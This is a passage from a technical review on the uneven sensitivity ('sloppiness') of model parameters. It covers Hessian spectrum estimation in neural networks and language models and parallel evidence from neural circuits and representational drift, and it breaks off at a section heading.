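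Larger networks required approximate methods. According to *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026), Vardan Papyan and, separately, Behrooz Ghorbani and co-workers estimated the spectra of image classifiers between 2018 and 2020. They found about as many outliers as classes, so a network that sorts pictures into ten categories would have about ten directions that are much stiffer than the rest, even if it had millions of weights.

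Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, trace such outliers to the nodes inside the network. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so the average output of a ReLU node is positive. As a result, for each class, a certain combination of weight changes shifts that class's score in the same direction on most inputs, which strongly affects the loss.

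Later work looked more closely at the bulk. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reported that the eigenvalues of well-trained networks follow a power law, meaning that their size falls as a fixed power of their rank, and pointed to a similar pattern in natural proteins. *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reported power laws in large language models as well. If the exponent is 1 and the largest eigenvalue is 1,000, the tenth is 100 and the thousandth is 1. Sensitivity then fades gradually, with no natural boundary between the directions that matter and those that do not.

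### Estimating a spectrum without storing the matrix

Researchers estimate the spectrum of a large network with a method called stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which needs only the products of the Hessian with chosen directions. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* obtains each product from two gradients:

Hv ≈ [gradient at (θ + εv) − gradient at (θ − εv)] / 2ε

The method starts with a random direction and multiplies it by the Hessian. It removes the part of the result that lies along directions it has already used, then multiplies the remainder by the Hessian and repeats. After m rounds it has m perpendicular directions and a small m-by-m matrix that describes how the Hessian acts on them. The eigenvalues of this matrix approximate those of the Hessian, and the largest become accurate first.

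Each approximate eigenvalue also has a weight, the share of the starting direction's squared length that lies along the matching eigenvectors. A random direction has components of similar size along all eigenvectors, so the weight estimates the share of all eigenvalues near that value. In a model with 168 million parameters, a weight of 0.001 stands for about 168,000 eigenvalues. *WinQ* (2026) describes the usual last steps, combining the results from several random starts and smoothing them into a curve.

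The number of rounds, m, limits how small an eigenvalue the method can distinguish from zero. As a rule of thumb, Meterez's team puts the limit at about 1/m² of the largest eigenvalue. They ran 1,200 rounds, enough to resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. Rounding errors gradually make the directions less perpendicular, which produces "ghosts", false copies of eigenvalues the method has already found. To prevent this, the team stored all 1,200 directions and kept correcting them, which took about 750 gigabytes of memory across 16 processors.

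Doing the same for a 120-billion-parameter model would take more than 500 terabytes. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but could not go beyond 10 rounds because ghosts appeared. *Hessian Spectral Analysis* also used 10 rounds for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter model. By the rule of thumb, 10 rounds resolve only eigenvalues within a factor of about 100 of the largest, so these spectra give little information about the bulk.

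Other settings can also distort the measured spectrum. In tests on Pythia-160M, a small language model, *Hessian Spectral Analysis* found clear outliers when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. The outliers disappeared when ε was 0.00001 or 0.01, and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. The amount of text also matters. When *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) reduced its sample from 1% of the training data to 0.01%, the largest eigenvalue grew and more of the spectrum became negative. Sample size seems to matter less above a certain point, since Meterez's team found no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

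Which eigenvalues count as near zero therefore depends partly on the measurement. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) counts an eigenvalue as negative only if its size exceeds 0.1% of the largest one, because its estimates cannot reliably separate smaller values from zero.

Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, estimate curvature without computing the Hessian. They take the direction of the next training step and find how large the step can be before the loss rises. If the loss is roughly quadratic, dividing 2 by that step size gives a measure of the curvature in that direction. This takes only five or six evaluations of the model, and the team used it on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. But the method measures only one direction, so it cannot show how many others are sloppy.

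### The spectrum of a language model

The most detailed measurement comes from Meterez's team, who trained a language model with 168 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and resolved its spectrum over six powers of ten. The spectrum often consisted of a head of large eigenvalues and a long tail that followed a power law. The number of eigenvalues in the head was about equal to the model's vocabulary size of 8,192 tokens.

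This resembles the older finding for image classifiers, because a language model in effect classifies each passage, with one class for each possible next token. The head made up about 0.005% of all directions, and its eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which computes a score for each token.

The eigenvectors in the tail were spread over all types of layers, roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each, so the sloppy directions were not confined to one part of the network that a developer could set aside for new learning. The spectrum changed little between the middle and the end of training.

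The head depended more than the tail on how distance was measured. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an algorithm that gives each weight its own step size. Measuring distances in Adam's units instead of raw weight values can change the eigenvalues, just as changing the units of a reaction rate can. When the team did this for a model trained on large batches of text, the separate head disappeared. The tail kept the same shape under both measures and at every batch size they tried.

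### Comparison with the biological models

In both fields, the sensitivities span many powers of ten and the eigenvectors mix many parameters, which in neural networks can belong to different layers. *Hessian Spectral Analysis* tested a common shortcut that ignores interactions between layers. For a language model with 600 million parameters, the error was 94% as large as the quantity being estimated. For a larger model fine-tuned on computer code, it was 121%. A weight change that looks harmless within one layer can therefore be harmful when combined with changes to another layer, and one that looks harmful can be harmless in combination.

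Eigenvalues are spaced differently in neural networks than in the 17 biological models, where each tenfold drop in sensitivity covered roughly the same number of eigenvalues. In the tail of the language model's spectrum, the power-law exponent was about 0.96 for the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains when the model's errors vanish. With an exponent of 1, each tenfold drop covers ten times as many eigenvalues as the one before. If 9 eigenvalues lie between 1 and 0.1, then 90 lie between 0.1 and 0.01, and 900 between 0.01 and 0.001. For the full Hessian the exponent was about 0.65, so the number grows even faster. Neural networks therefore have a much larger proportion of very sloppy directions than they would if their eigenvalues were evenly spread.

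Some of the apparent contrast comes from how researchers plot the spectra. Suppose a model has the eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and so on down to 0.000001. They are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, but on an ordinary axis 100 and 10 look like outliers and the rest form a spike at zero. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) found that the eigenvalues of an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters became evenly spread across scales during training, much like those of a biological model. The shape of the spectrum therefore varies between networks.

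Because of their design, neural networks also have many parameter directions with no effect at all. The six sloppy models that Chis's team tested had none, at least when an experimenter could measure enough molecules.

### Exact symmetries

An exact symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves every output the same for every input. Suppose a ReLU node multiplies its input by 2 and the next layer multiplies the node's output by 3. An input of 5 becomes 10 and then 30. If we double the first weight to 4 and halve the second to 1.5, the input becomes 20 and then 30 again. A negative input gives zero in both cases. We can do the same to a whole layer by doubling all its weights and any constants it adds, then halving all the weights in the next layer.

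Each ReLU node gives one such rescaling. As with the weight and scale factor described earlier, the loss depends only on a product, so each rescaling gives a direction with an eigenvalue of exactly zero at a minimum of the loss.

Rescaling alone cannot explain the bulk of the insensitive directions, because each hidden node gives only one rescaling and a network has far fewer nodes than weights. Kühn and Rosenow trained a network with 410,880 weights and two hidden layers of 128 nodes each. Its 256 rescalings account for about 0.06% of all directions.

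### Approximate symmetries

Kühn and Rosenow attribute most of the bulk to symmetries that would be exact if the network had no ReLU. Without ReLU, each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights, so two successive layers are equivalent to a single table. A network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden nodes and 3 outputs has 460 weights, but its combined table has only 60 entries. That leaves 400 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the combined table or the network's output.

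ReLU breaks most of these symmetries, but often only weakly. Suppose two hidden nodes receive the signals a and b, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. We add a tenth of b to the first node's signal and compensate by reducing the second node's outgoing weight from 1 to 0.9.

| Signals a and b | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 2.3 + 2.7 = 5 |
| −2 and −3 | 0 | 0 |
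| 1 and −1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The compensation is perfect when both nodes are active or both are inactive. It fails when only one is active, so the change still affects the loss, but less than it would without the compensation.

To test the idea, Kühn and Rosenow gradually turned a linear network into a ReLU network. They multiplied negative signals by 1 − ε, so ε = 0 gave the linear network and ε = 1 gave ordinary ReLU. In their network with 460 weights, the eigenvalues of 20 rescaling directions stayed at exactly zero. The eigenvalues of the other 380 formerly flat directions rose roughly in proportion to ε², so at ε = 0.1 they were about a hundredth of their final size. At ε = 1, a small gap still separated them from the large eigenvalues.

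They then asked whether the eigenvectors of the bulk still pointed in the formerly flat directions. Those directions make up so much of the space that even a random direction would lie 87% within them, so the overlap has to be compared with that baseline. The more telling result is that the stiffest directions had almost no overlap with the formerly flat ones, while the bulk lay almost entirely within them.

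The network with 410,880 weights gave a similar result after training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. A linear version would have about 900 sensitive directions. In the real network, the 900 or so largest eigenvalues also belonged to directions outside the flat space, apart from nine outliers that partly overlapped with it. Kühn and Rosenow could compute only the 5,000 largest eigenvalues, but the matching eigenvectors covered 95% of the 900 sensitive directions. The remaining 400,000 or so eigenvectors must therefore, on average, lie almost entirely within the flat space.

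They obtained this clean result by altering the images so that 100 patterns of variation were equally strong and the rest were very weak. With the original images, the boundary was blurred, although the stiffest directions still overlapped much less with the flat space. The network was also simple and classified only 53% of the test images correctly. It is not yet known whether approximate symmetries explain the bulk of a large language model equally well.

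### Inputs that hardly vary

Weights can also appear unimportant because the inputs they multiply barely vary in the data. Suppose a model predicts ax₁ + bx₂, where x₁ and x₂ average zero and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, respectively. If the loss is half the mean squared error, the curvature along each weight is the average square of its input, which is 1 for a and 0.0001 for b. Raising a by 1 from its best value increases the loss by 0.5, but raising b by 1 increases it by only 0.00005. If a later input has x₂ = 1, however, the change to b shifts the prediction by 1.

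In their photograph experiment, Kühn and Rosenow counted the insensitive directions from each source. The linear comparison had 409,980. Of these, 383,232 (about 93%) came from symmetries and left the outputs unchanged for any input. The other 26,748 had little effect only because the images varied so little along the relevant patterns. The proportion depends on the network's size and on how many patterns one counts as weak, so it may not hold elsewhere.

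Real inputs often vary much more along some patterns than others. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the input correlation matrix, which contains the average product of every pair of input features. Each eigenvalue of the matrix shows how strongly the data vary along one independent pattern. For photographs, text and recordings of birds, the eigenvalues covered a very large range and were spread nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Mao and colleagues call such data sloppy.

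In a linear model with squared error, the Hessian is the input correlation matrix, repeated for each output. Sloppy data therefore make the model sloppy, even if every weight has a separate role. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that found a close relation between the Hessian spectra of deep networks, which are nonlinear, and the input correlations.

### A shared path through prediction space

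Uneven data may also explain why very different networks make similar predictions as they learn. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) compared networks with different designs, training algorithms and settings. The networks had between 0.6 million and 50 million weights, so their weights could not be compared directly. The study instead compared the probabilities each network gave to every class for every image, at many points during training.

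For 50,000 images and ten classes, each such list contains 450,000 independent probabilities, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Mao's team measured the distances between these points and looked for a map with fewer dimensions that preserved them. For CIFAR-10, they found that two dimensions captured 71% of this pairwise structure and 50 captured 98%. All the networks began near the point where every class is equally likely and moved towards the right answers along similar paths.

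These are paths of predictions, not weights, so they do not show that training changed only 50 combinations of weights. Mao and colleagues note that the networks differed greatly in weight space.

The result resembles the hyper-ribbons of systems biology, but it needs a different explanation. A sum of decaying exponentials can produce only a narrow range of smooth curves, whereas a large enough neural network can fit almost anything, including random labels, so the set of all its possible predictions is not thin. Mao and colleagues argue that the task itself keeps training within a small part of that set.

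They support this by comparing the deep networks with linear networks trained on the same images, which followed similar paths even though they never fitted the data perfectly. A map built only from the linear networks also preserved the distances between the deep networks well. This resemblance gave them a reason to study linear models, whose training they could work out exactly.

#### What controls the number of dimensions

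Suppose a linear model learns from n examples, and r is the list of its errors on them. Each step of gradient descent changes the errors according to

r(t + 1) = (I − ηK) r(t)

where I is the identity matrix and η is the step size. K is an n-by-n matrix that contains the product of every pair of inputs, divided by n. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the input correlation matrix. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ.

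Training quickly shrinks errors along the strong patterns but hardly changes those along the weak ones, as in the earlier account of training near a minimum. Models that start with different weights therefore all correct the same strong patterns first.

Mao's team identified three quantities that control how many dimensions the paths need.

- **The slope of the data, c.** They assumed that each eigenvalue of K is smaller than the one before by a factor of e^c. A larger c means sloppier data.
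- **The strength of the target relative to the initial weights.** If the correct weights are typically ten times larger than the random initial ones, the shared target contributes about a hundred times as much to the squared initial errors as the random start does. All the models then have nearly the same errors to correct, and their paths stay close together.
- **The number of training steps, T.** Longer training gives the models time to move along weaker patterns, where their different starting points can add new dimensions.

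The team counted the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation among the paths. When the target was more than about nine times as strong as the random initial weights, fewer than three dimensions were enough over a broad range of slopes and training times. The paths needed many more dimensions when the initial weights were relatively strong and the data were not sloppy.

The three quantities also interact. Sloppier data make the variation due to random starts fade faster from one dimension to the next, but they can make the variation due to the target fade more slowly. A steeper slope therefore does not always mean fewer dimensions. Mao and colleagues extended the analysis to training on random batches of data and to penalties on large weights. The details changed in both cases, but the paths could still be low-dimensional.

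The 2023 study also trained deep networks on artificial inputs, some with a steep slope and some with almost none. The training paths could be described with few dimensions in both cases, so sloppy inputs are not strictly necessary for such paths. One possible reason comes from Mao's extension to kernel models, which compare inputs through a fixed measure of similarity instead of a simple product. The resulting matrix K can have rapidly shrinking eigenvalues even when the input correlation matrix does not. Deep networks may create similar unevenness through their internal processing, but the linear analysis does not prove that they do.

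### Data and depth

Two studies from 2026 examined the same question through the Hessian of linear networks. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derived how the largest eigenvalue depends on the inputs, the labels and the number of layers L. They assumed that the inputs vary equally in all directions, that the layers are balanced in strength and that the network fits the data perfectly. For classification with squared error, the largest eigenvalue is then

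L × s^(1/L) × p^(1 − 1/L)

where s is the strength of the inputs and p is the share of examples in the most common class. With two layers and s = 1, ten equally common classes give 0.63. If one class makes up half of the examples, the value rises to 1.41.

The prediction about class shares held when the team used ordinary, unbalanced initial weights, and roughly held when they added a nonlinear function. It failed when they used raw images, whose patterns vary unequally. This fits the emphasis Mao's team places on the inputs, although the experiment tested only the largest eigenvalue, not the bulk.

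*Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the spectrum can split without uneven data. In deep linear networks trained on perfectly balanced inputs and targets, the non-zero eigenvalues still formed two groups. Those in the upper group were about L times as large as those in the lower one, where L is the number of layers. The ratio closely matched L in simulations with two to seven layers.

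Some changes to a network's overall function can be made in any layer, while others can be made in only one. If a signal already passes through the whole network, every layer can change the network's response to it, and the sensitivities of all L layers add up. If the network currently discards part of the input, only the first layer can let it through, because the later layers never receive it. Likewise, only the last layer can send a signal to an unused output.

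The paper's title overstates its result. Deng and colleagues accept that uneven data also affect the Hessian, and they prove only that a split can arise without uneven data. The split is also modest. Seven layers give a ratio of seven and a hundred would give a hundred, whereas the eigenvalues of the 168-million-parameter language model differed by a factor of about a million. Depth may help separate the outliers from the bulk, but most of that range must come from something else, such as uneven inputs or weakly broken symmetries.

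## Uneven sensitivity and lasting change in brain circuits

Synapses, the connections between neurons, strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over hours and days, even in adult animals, but familiar skills and perceptions stay much the same. This may be because most of these changes are along sloppy directions. Testing this directly would require tracking every synapse in a working circuit and measuring how each combination of changes affects behaviour. The main studies have instead used recordings of neural activity or simulated circuits, which are easier to obtain.

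### Cultured neurons over several days

In *Sloppiness in Spontaneously Active Neuronal Networks*, Panas, Amin and colleagues (2015) grew neurons from embryonic rats on chips with 4,096 electrodes. The neurons came from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. They connected at random in the dish and fired spontaneously. After the cultures had matured for 24 days, the team began a series of 15-minute recordings, which covered 92 hours in one culture and 44 hours in two others.

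From one recording to the next, the overall distribution of firing rates stayed much the same, but about a quarter of the neurons changed their firing rates by more than half.

To measure sensitivity, the team needed a model with parameters. They picked 100 random groups of ten neurons from each culture and divided the recordings into bins of 5 milliseconds. In each bin a neuron either fired (x = 1) or stayed silent (x = −1), which gives 1,024 possible patterns for a group. The model assigns each pattern a probability proportional to

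exp(Σ h_j x_j + Σ J_jk x_j x_k)

The ten biases h_j set how readily each neuron fires. The 45 couplings J_jk, one for each pair, set how strongly two neurons tend to fire or stay silent together. The team adjusted these 55 parameters until the model matched every neuron's firing rate and every pair's rate of joint firing. They then calculated the model's Fisher information matrix.

The models were sloppy, and the stiffest direction alone accounted for about 80% of the total sensitivity. Between recordings, the parameters moved mostly along sloppy directions. In one group recorded twice, 18 hours apart, the earlier parameter values explained only 61% of the variation in the later ones, but the stiffest direction was almost identical. The most sensitive parameters belonged to a few highly active neurons, whose activity changed less and more slowly than that of the others. Panas and colleagues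 propose that these few neurons keep the network's activity stable while most neurons remain free to change.

The contrast faded after the second day, when the sensitive parameters also changed noticeably. The stiff directions were therefore slower to change, but not fixed.

The fitted parameters would shift somewhat along sloppy directions even if nothing in the culture had changed, because the data determine those directions poorly. The team checked for this by generating artificial recordings from each fitted model and fitting the model again. The changes found in the real recordings were larger than the errors from this refitting.

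The link between activity and sensitivity is harder to interpret because part of it follows from the form of the model. Raising the bias of an isolated neuron by 0.05 increases its firing rate by about 10%. That adds one spike per second if the neuron fires 10 times a second, but only one spike every hundred seconds if it fires once every ten seconds, which hardly affects the patterns. Unequal firing rates are therefore enough to make the model unevenly sensitive. In the team's comparison, models with the same firing rates but no couplings had their sensitivity concentrated in even fewer parameters than the models of the real data.

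The parameters also describe activity, not synapses. Two neurons with no synapse between them can have a strong coupling if both receive input from a third. The study shows that firing statistics changed mainly in ways that left the common patterns intact. It does not show which synapses changed, or whether such changes would preserve behaviour, since a culture of neurons has no behaviour to measure.

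Panas and colleagues found similar sloppiness in recordings of 140 neurons in the visual cortex of a lightly anaesthetised macaque. The recordings came from a single 15-minute session, so they provide no evidence about change over days.

### Brain states and responses to sound

If stiff directions control a network's collective activity, the network's parameters should move along them when that activity changes. *Cortical state transitions and stimulus response evolve along stiff and sloppy parameter dimensions, respectively* (Ponce-Alvarez, Mochol and colleagues, 2020) tested this in the auditory cortex of six anaesthetised rats. Under anaesthesia, the cortex drifts between synchronized states, in which neurons fire and fall silent together, and desynchronized states, in which they fire more independently. The team played short clicks every few seconds and fitted the same kind of ten-neuron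 model to each 100-second stretch of the activity between clicks.

The sensitivities were more stable than the parameters. Over half an hour, the Fisher matrices had an average correlation of 0.88 with their earlier values, compared with 0.55 for the biases and 0.23 for the couplings. As in the cultures, most of the spontaneous change was along sloppy directions, and estimation error did not fully explain it.

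The smaller movements along stiff directions were related to the state of the cortex, which the team measured as the share of 20-millisecond bins in which no recorded neuron fired. In five of the six rats, the firing rates and correlations whose parameters were most sensitive followed this state most closely. The clicks, by contrast, produced the strongest responses in neurons whose parameters were sloppy. Ponce-Alvarez and colleagues suggest that this lets the cortex register a sound without disturbing its other activity.

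Firing rates complicate these results too, because the sensitive neurons were again the most active ones, and active neurons have the most influence on whether a bin is silent. The team also measured each neuron's average response to the clicks relative to its earlier activity, so a quiet neuron needed few extra spikes to show a large relative increase. However, the sensitive neurons were also more central in the network of correlated activity, and simulated data with the same firing rates and a shared rise and fall in activity did not reproduce that structure.

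The experiment tracked activity over minutes to hours and involved no learning. The team hypothesizes that synapses onto the sloppy neurons change more easily. It also expects that learning could substantially alter collective activity, which would require movement along stiff directions.

### A worm with a different spectrum

Neural activity is not always sloppy in the strict sense. Lee, Chen and Daniels (2022), in *Discovering sparse control strategies in neural activity*, fitted a related model to groups of 50 neurons in immobilized *C. elegans* roundworms. The model represented each neuron by whether its calcium level was rising, falling or steady. The output of interest was synchrony, meaning how many neurons were in each state, regardless of which ones.

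The team then simulated small disturbances in which one neuron occasionally copied the state of another. A few combinations of disturbances had by far the largest effect on synchrony, but the leading eigenvalues fell only in proportion to 1/rank, so the tenth was about a tenth of the first. If each eigenvalue had been a third of the one before, the tenth would have been nearly 20,000 times smaller than the first. Lee and colleagues conclude that the activity is "not conventionally sloppy". The decline resembles the tail of the language model's spectrum in the previous section, although in the worm it became steeper after the first few dozen eigenvalues.

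A few "pivotal" neurons dominated the most sensitive directions, much as in the rat studies. But their identities often changed when the team chose another group of 50 or repeated the random sampling. Shuffling the couplings between pairs preserved the general pattern. The worm data therefore support uneven sensitivity but do not identify a permanent core of important neurons. Synchrony does not distinguish between neurons, so a specific movement could still depend on specific cells. The team did not disturb any real worms, and each recording lasted only about eight minutes.

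### Variable parameters and near-perfect performance

Biologists can recognize the same neuron in different crabs and compare its properties. The strengths of its synapses vary widely between animals, and so do the numbers of its ion channels, the proteins that let electric charge cross the cell's membrane. Bauer and colleagues argue that this variation should be expected even in a circuit that performs almost as well as physics allows, provided that its performance depends on its parameters in a sloppy way. On their account, the variation need not mean that evolution has tuned these circuits imprecisely.

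#### The entropy argument

Suppose each circuit in a population has K parameters, and the population must reach a certain average performance. Bauer's team asks how widely the parameters can then vary. They measure this variation by the entropy of the parameter distribution, which is larger when the values are more spread out. The distribution with the largest possible entropy gives each parameter setting a probability proportional to e^(F/T), where F is the setting's performance and T sets how much performance the population can lose.

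Near the optimum, performance falls by ½ d′Hd, just as the loss of a trained network rises. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the parameters typically vary by √(T/λ). Each direction costs the same amount of performance on average, T/2. Adding up these costs and expressing T through the entropy S gives

average shortfall = K Λ e^(2S/K) / (4πe)

where Λ is the geometric mean of the eigenvalues and S/K is the entropy per parameter.

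Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 1 and each of the others is a tenth of the one before. Going from 10 parameters to 20, with the same entropy per parameter, makes the shortfall 50,000 times smaller, because the added directions are very sloppy and lower Λ. If all the eigenvalues were 1, the shortfall would double. With enough parameters, a sloppy system can therefore come arbitrarily close to its best average performance while its parameters remain variable.

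*Optimization principles, revisited* (Bialek, 2026) extends the result to eigenvalues that fall as a power of their rank, if the exponent is greater than 1. The tail of the language model's spectrum in the previous section does not meet this condition, so the argument does not directly apply to it.

The entropy per parameter also averages over very different directions. In the 10-parameter example, if the geometric mean of the spreads is 1, the stiffest combination varies by only about 0.006 and the sloppiest by about 180. With 20 parameters, the sloppiest would vary by about 56,000. The quadratic formula is unlikely to hold over such distances, and real cells cannot make unlimited numbers of channels. The argument explains why high performance is compatible with variation, but its exact numbers depend on the quadratic formula.

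#### Human and insect eyes

The light-sensitive cells of the human retina are arranged rather irregularly, whereas the lenses of an insect's eye form a nearly perfect grid. Bauer and colleagues calculated how much information about natural scenes 1,141 receptors would collect in each kind of arrangement, treating the positions of the cells as the parameters. A regular grid was always best, but according to Bialek a completely random arrangement was only a few percent worse over a wide range of conditions. The sloppiest changes were long waves of displacement, in which neighbouring cells move together and the spacing between them hardly changes.

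In an insect's eye, each receptor looks through its own lens, so the spacing of the receptors also sets the size of the lenses. Large lenses divide the view into coarse pixels. Small lenses blur the image because light spreads out as it passes through a narrow opening. For a lens of width d on a head of radius R, the pixel size is about d/R and the blur is about w/d, where w is the wavelength of light. The two are equal when

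d = √(wR)

For a head with a radius of 1 millimetre and light with a wavelength of 0.5 micrometres, the best lens width is about 22 micrometres. Bialek says that Horace Barlow measured insects in a museum collection in the 1950s and found that lens size does grow with the square root of head size.

An irregular grid would worsen the images formed by many lenses, because it would make them too large or too small. Changes that are sloppy in the human eye are therefore stiff in the insect eye. Having many parameters does not guarantee that they can change freely, because an additional physical constraint can prevent it.

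#### The crab's rhythm and a recurrent network

A small circuit in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that controls the stomach, produces a steady rhythm for processing food. Bauer and colleagues simulated a version with three types of neuron and 20 parameters, which set the numbers of different ion channels. They scored it by how closely either the period of the rhythm or the share of each cycle that one neuron spent firing matched a target. For both scores, they reported eigenvalues spread almost evenly over ten powers of ten, so some combinations of parameters could vary 100,000 times as much as others for the same effect on the score.

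Each score is the squared error of a single number, so at the target its Hessian is proportional to J′J, where J has only one row. The exact Hessian can therefore have only one nonzero eigenvalue, and the other 19 values in this spread probably come from the numerical method or effects beyond second order. The circuit has many nearly free directions under such a score, but a crab needs the period and the timing of all the neurons to be right at once, which would make more directions stiff.

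The team's recurrent network gives firmer evidence because its output is a whole curve. The network has 100 simulated neurons connected in loops and is scored by comparing its response over time with a target response. When the team varied only the 100 weights that combine the neurons' activity into an output, the eigenvalues spanned more than ten orders of magnitude. When they varied the 10,000 internal connections, only about 100 eigenvalues were clearly above zero, spanning about five orders of magnitude. Bauer and colleagues attribute most of the flat directions to redundancy, since adjusting the output weights can compensate for many changes to the internal connections.

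Sloppiness depends on the task as well as the number of parameters. When the team trained an image classifier on randomly assigned labels, it learned them perfectly, but its spectrum did not become sloppy.

### Representational drift

Representational drift is evidence that one circuit moves through many settings during its life, which differences between individuals do not show. In drift, the neurons that respond to a place, sight or smell change over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. For example, place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular location, but which cells represent that location changes over time. Researchers have also observed drift in several areas of the cortex.

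In *Stability through plasticity*, Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025) model drift as random movement among weight settings that all produce the same behaviour. In their network, input neurons send signals through adjustable weights to a middle layer. A middle neuron is silent if its total input is below 0. Above 0, its activity rises with the input until it saturates at 5. Fixed output weights then convert the middle layer's activity into a readout, which stands for behaviour.

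Weights can change freely in this network in three ways.

- **The inputs to the middle neurons stay the same.** If the network has more input neurons than stored input patterns, some weight changes cancel out for every stored pattern. The simulated network had 15 input neurons, 12 middle neurons and 8 patterns, so 84 of its 180 weight dimensions were free in this sense.
- **The inputs change but the activity does not.** A silent neuron stays silent if its input falls from −1 to −3, and a saturated one stays saturated if its input rises from 6 to 8.
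- **The activity changes but the readout does not.** One neuron can become more active while another becomes less active, so that their effects on the readout cancel.

Someone recording the middle neurons would see only the third kind of change, which is the drift. All three kinds leave the readout exactly unchanged for the stored patterns, so they are in the null space, not just sloppy. But the second kind can continue only up to a threshold, and the first may affect the response to a new pattern.

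#### Robustness against ease of learning

Random movement through these solutions gradually made more neurons silent or saturated. A neuron with an activity of exactly 2.5 needs an input of exactly 2.5, but a silent neuron can have any input below 0. So if the weights are allowed to grow large enough, many more weight settings produce silent or saturated neurons than intermediate ones, and random movement reaches them more often.

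Suppose that the readout is the sum of two neurons' activities and should equal 5.

| Inputs to the two neurons | Readout | Readout if both inputs rise by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 and −3 | 5 | 5 |

The second solution is more robust but harder to change. If the correct readout became 4, a small adjustment of either input would not change the readout, so the gradient would be zero and learning could not start. Natrajan and Fitzgerald found this trade-off in simulations, where drift towards large weights protected stored memories from random weight changes but reduced the number of new memories the network could learn. Artificial networks can face the same difficulty.

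The proposed remedy, "allocation", is a separate process that moves the neurons' inputs for a new pattern into the middle of the responsive range before the network learns it. The network then learns the pattern by gradient descent, and drift makes the new memory more robust. With allocation, the simulated network could store as many patterns as it had input neurons. Periods of drift between lessons also reduced, but did not eliminate, the damage that ordinary gradient descent did to earlier memories.

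A version of the method that changes only the weight combinations for the new pattern avoids the damage completely. But calculating those combinations requires knowing all past, present and future input patterns, and the network cannot store more patterns than it has input neurons. Natrajan and Fitzgerald do not present this version as a literal account of the brain.

The model also assumes the main point at issue, because the simulation allows only random changes that preserve the readout. It shows what restricting changes in this way could achieve, but a real brain would need some mechanism to enforce this limit. Most distinctively, the model predicts that the inputs to neurons that fall silent after learning will start near the firing threshold and wander far below it as drift continues. Researchers have not yet tested this in brain regions that show drift.

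### Other explanations of drift

Neurons can change their responses even if no synapse changes. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) attributes much of this drift to changes in excitability, which is how easily a neuron fires. In the paper's simulated networks, neurons with similar roles inhibit one another. If one becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less, so they fire more and partly compensate for it. The inputs that the neighbours respond to most strongly then shift slightly, although the synapses and output weights stay the same.

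The mechanism reproduced several experimental findings in a network of 2,592 neurons. Neurons dropped in and out of the active group, and activity became less similar to the first day's over time. A decoder, a program that identifies the stimulus from neural activity, worked less well on later days if it was trained only on the first. A decoder trained on many days worked almost as well as one trained afresh each day. So when an experimenter's decoder fails, that does not prove that the brain must keep adjusting its own readout.

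This account gives another reason not to treat the fitted parameters in the rat studies as synapses. Changes in excitability alter how neurons fire together, so they could change the fitted couplings even if the synapses stay fixed.

Haimerl and Machens propose a way to distinguish the two explanations. If synapses stay fixed, changes in excitability can shift a neuron's preferred stimulus only by a limited amount. In their simulation of noisy synaptic learning, the preferences eventually drifted across the whole range. Recordings from the motor cortex show limited shifts, which fits the excitability account. However, the shifts in the synaptic simulation were also limited at first, so a short experiment might not distinguish the two.

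Some apparent drift may come from small changes in the animal's behavior. Haimerl and Machens cite recordings from the hippocampus of flying bats in which changes in the flight path accounted for all of the apparent drift. Such cases would provide no evidence that a circuit's parameters change freely.

The evidence is also divided on whether drift avoids the activity that matters for behaviour. Natrajan and Fitzgerald cite experiments in which certain dimensions of activity stayed stable. Godin and Thivierge (2026), in *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, cite a growing number of studies that also find drift in the dimensions carrying the relevant information. If drift does affect those dimensions, a fixed readout would gradually fail, and later stages of the brain would have to adapt.

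Godin and Thivierge show in simulations that this is possible. Their learning rule tracks the main patterns of activity as they change and continually adjusts the output weights to match. The rule relies on an explicit error signal, and they describe it as an abstraction, not a detailed biological mechanism. If a brain worked this way, a change along a direction that would be stiff with a fixed readout could still be harmless, as long as the readout adjusted quickly enough.

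## When an insensitive direction is free to change

The case for steering new learning into sloppy directions has three steps.

1. A direction in the weights has a small eigenvalue.
2. Moving the weights along it therefore leaves the model's behaviour unchanged.
3. The direction is therefore available for new learning.

The measured spectra support the first statement for most directions in a trained network. The second seems to follow from the first by definition, since a small eigenvalue means low curvature, but it also depends on how we measure distance, how many directions change at once and which inputs the curvature averages over. The third depends on a separate question, whether a model can learn anything from changes along such directions.

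### Changing the units of the weights

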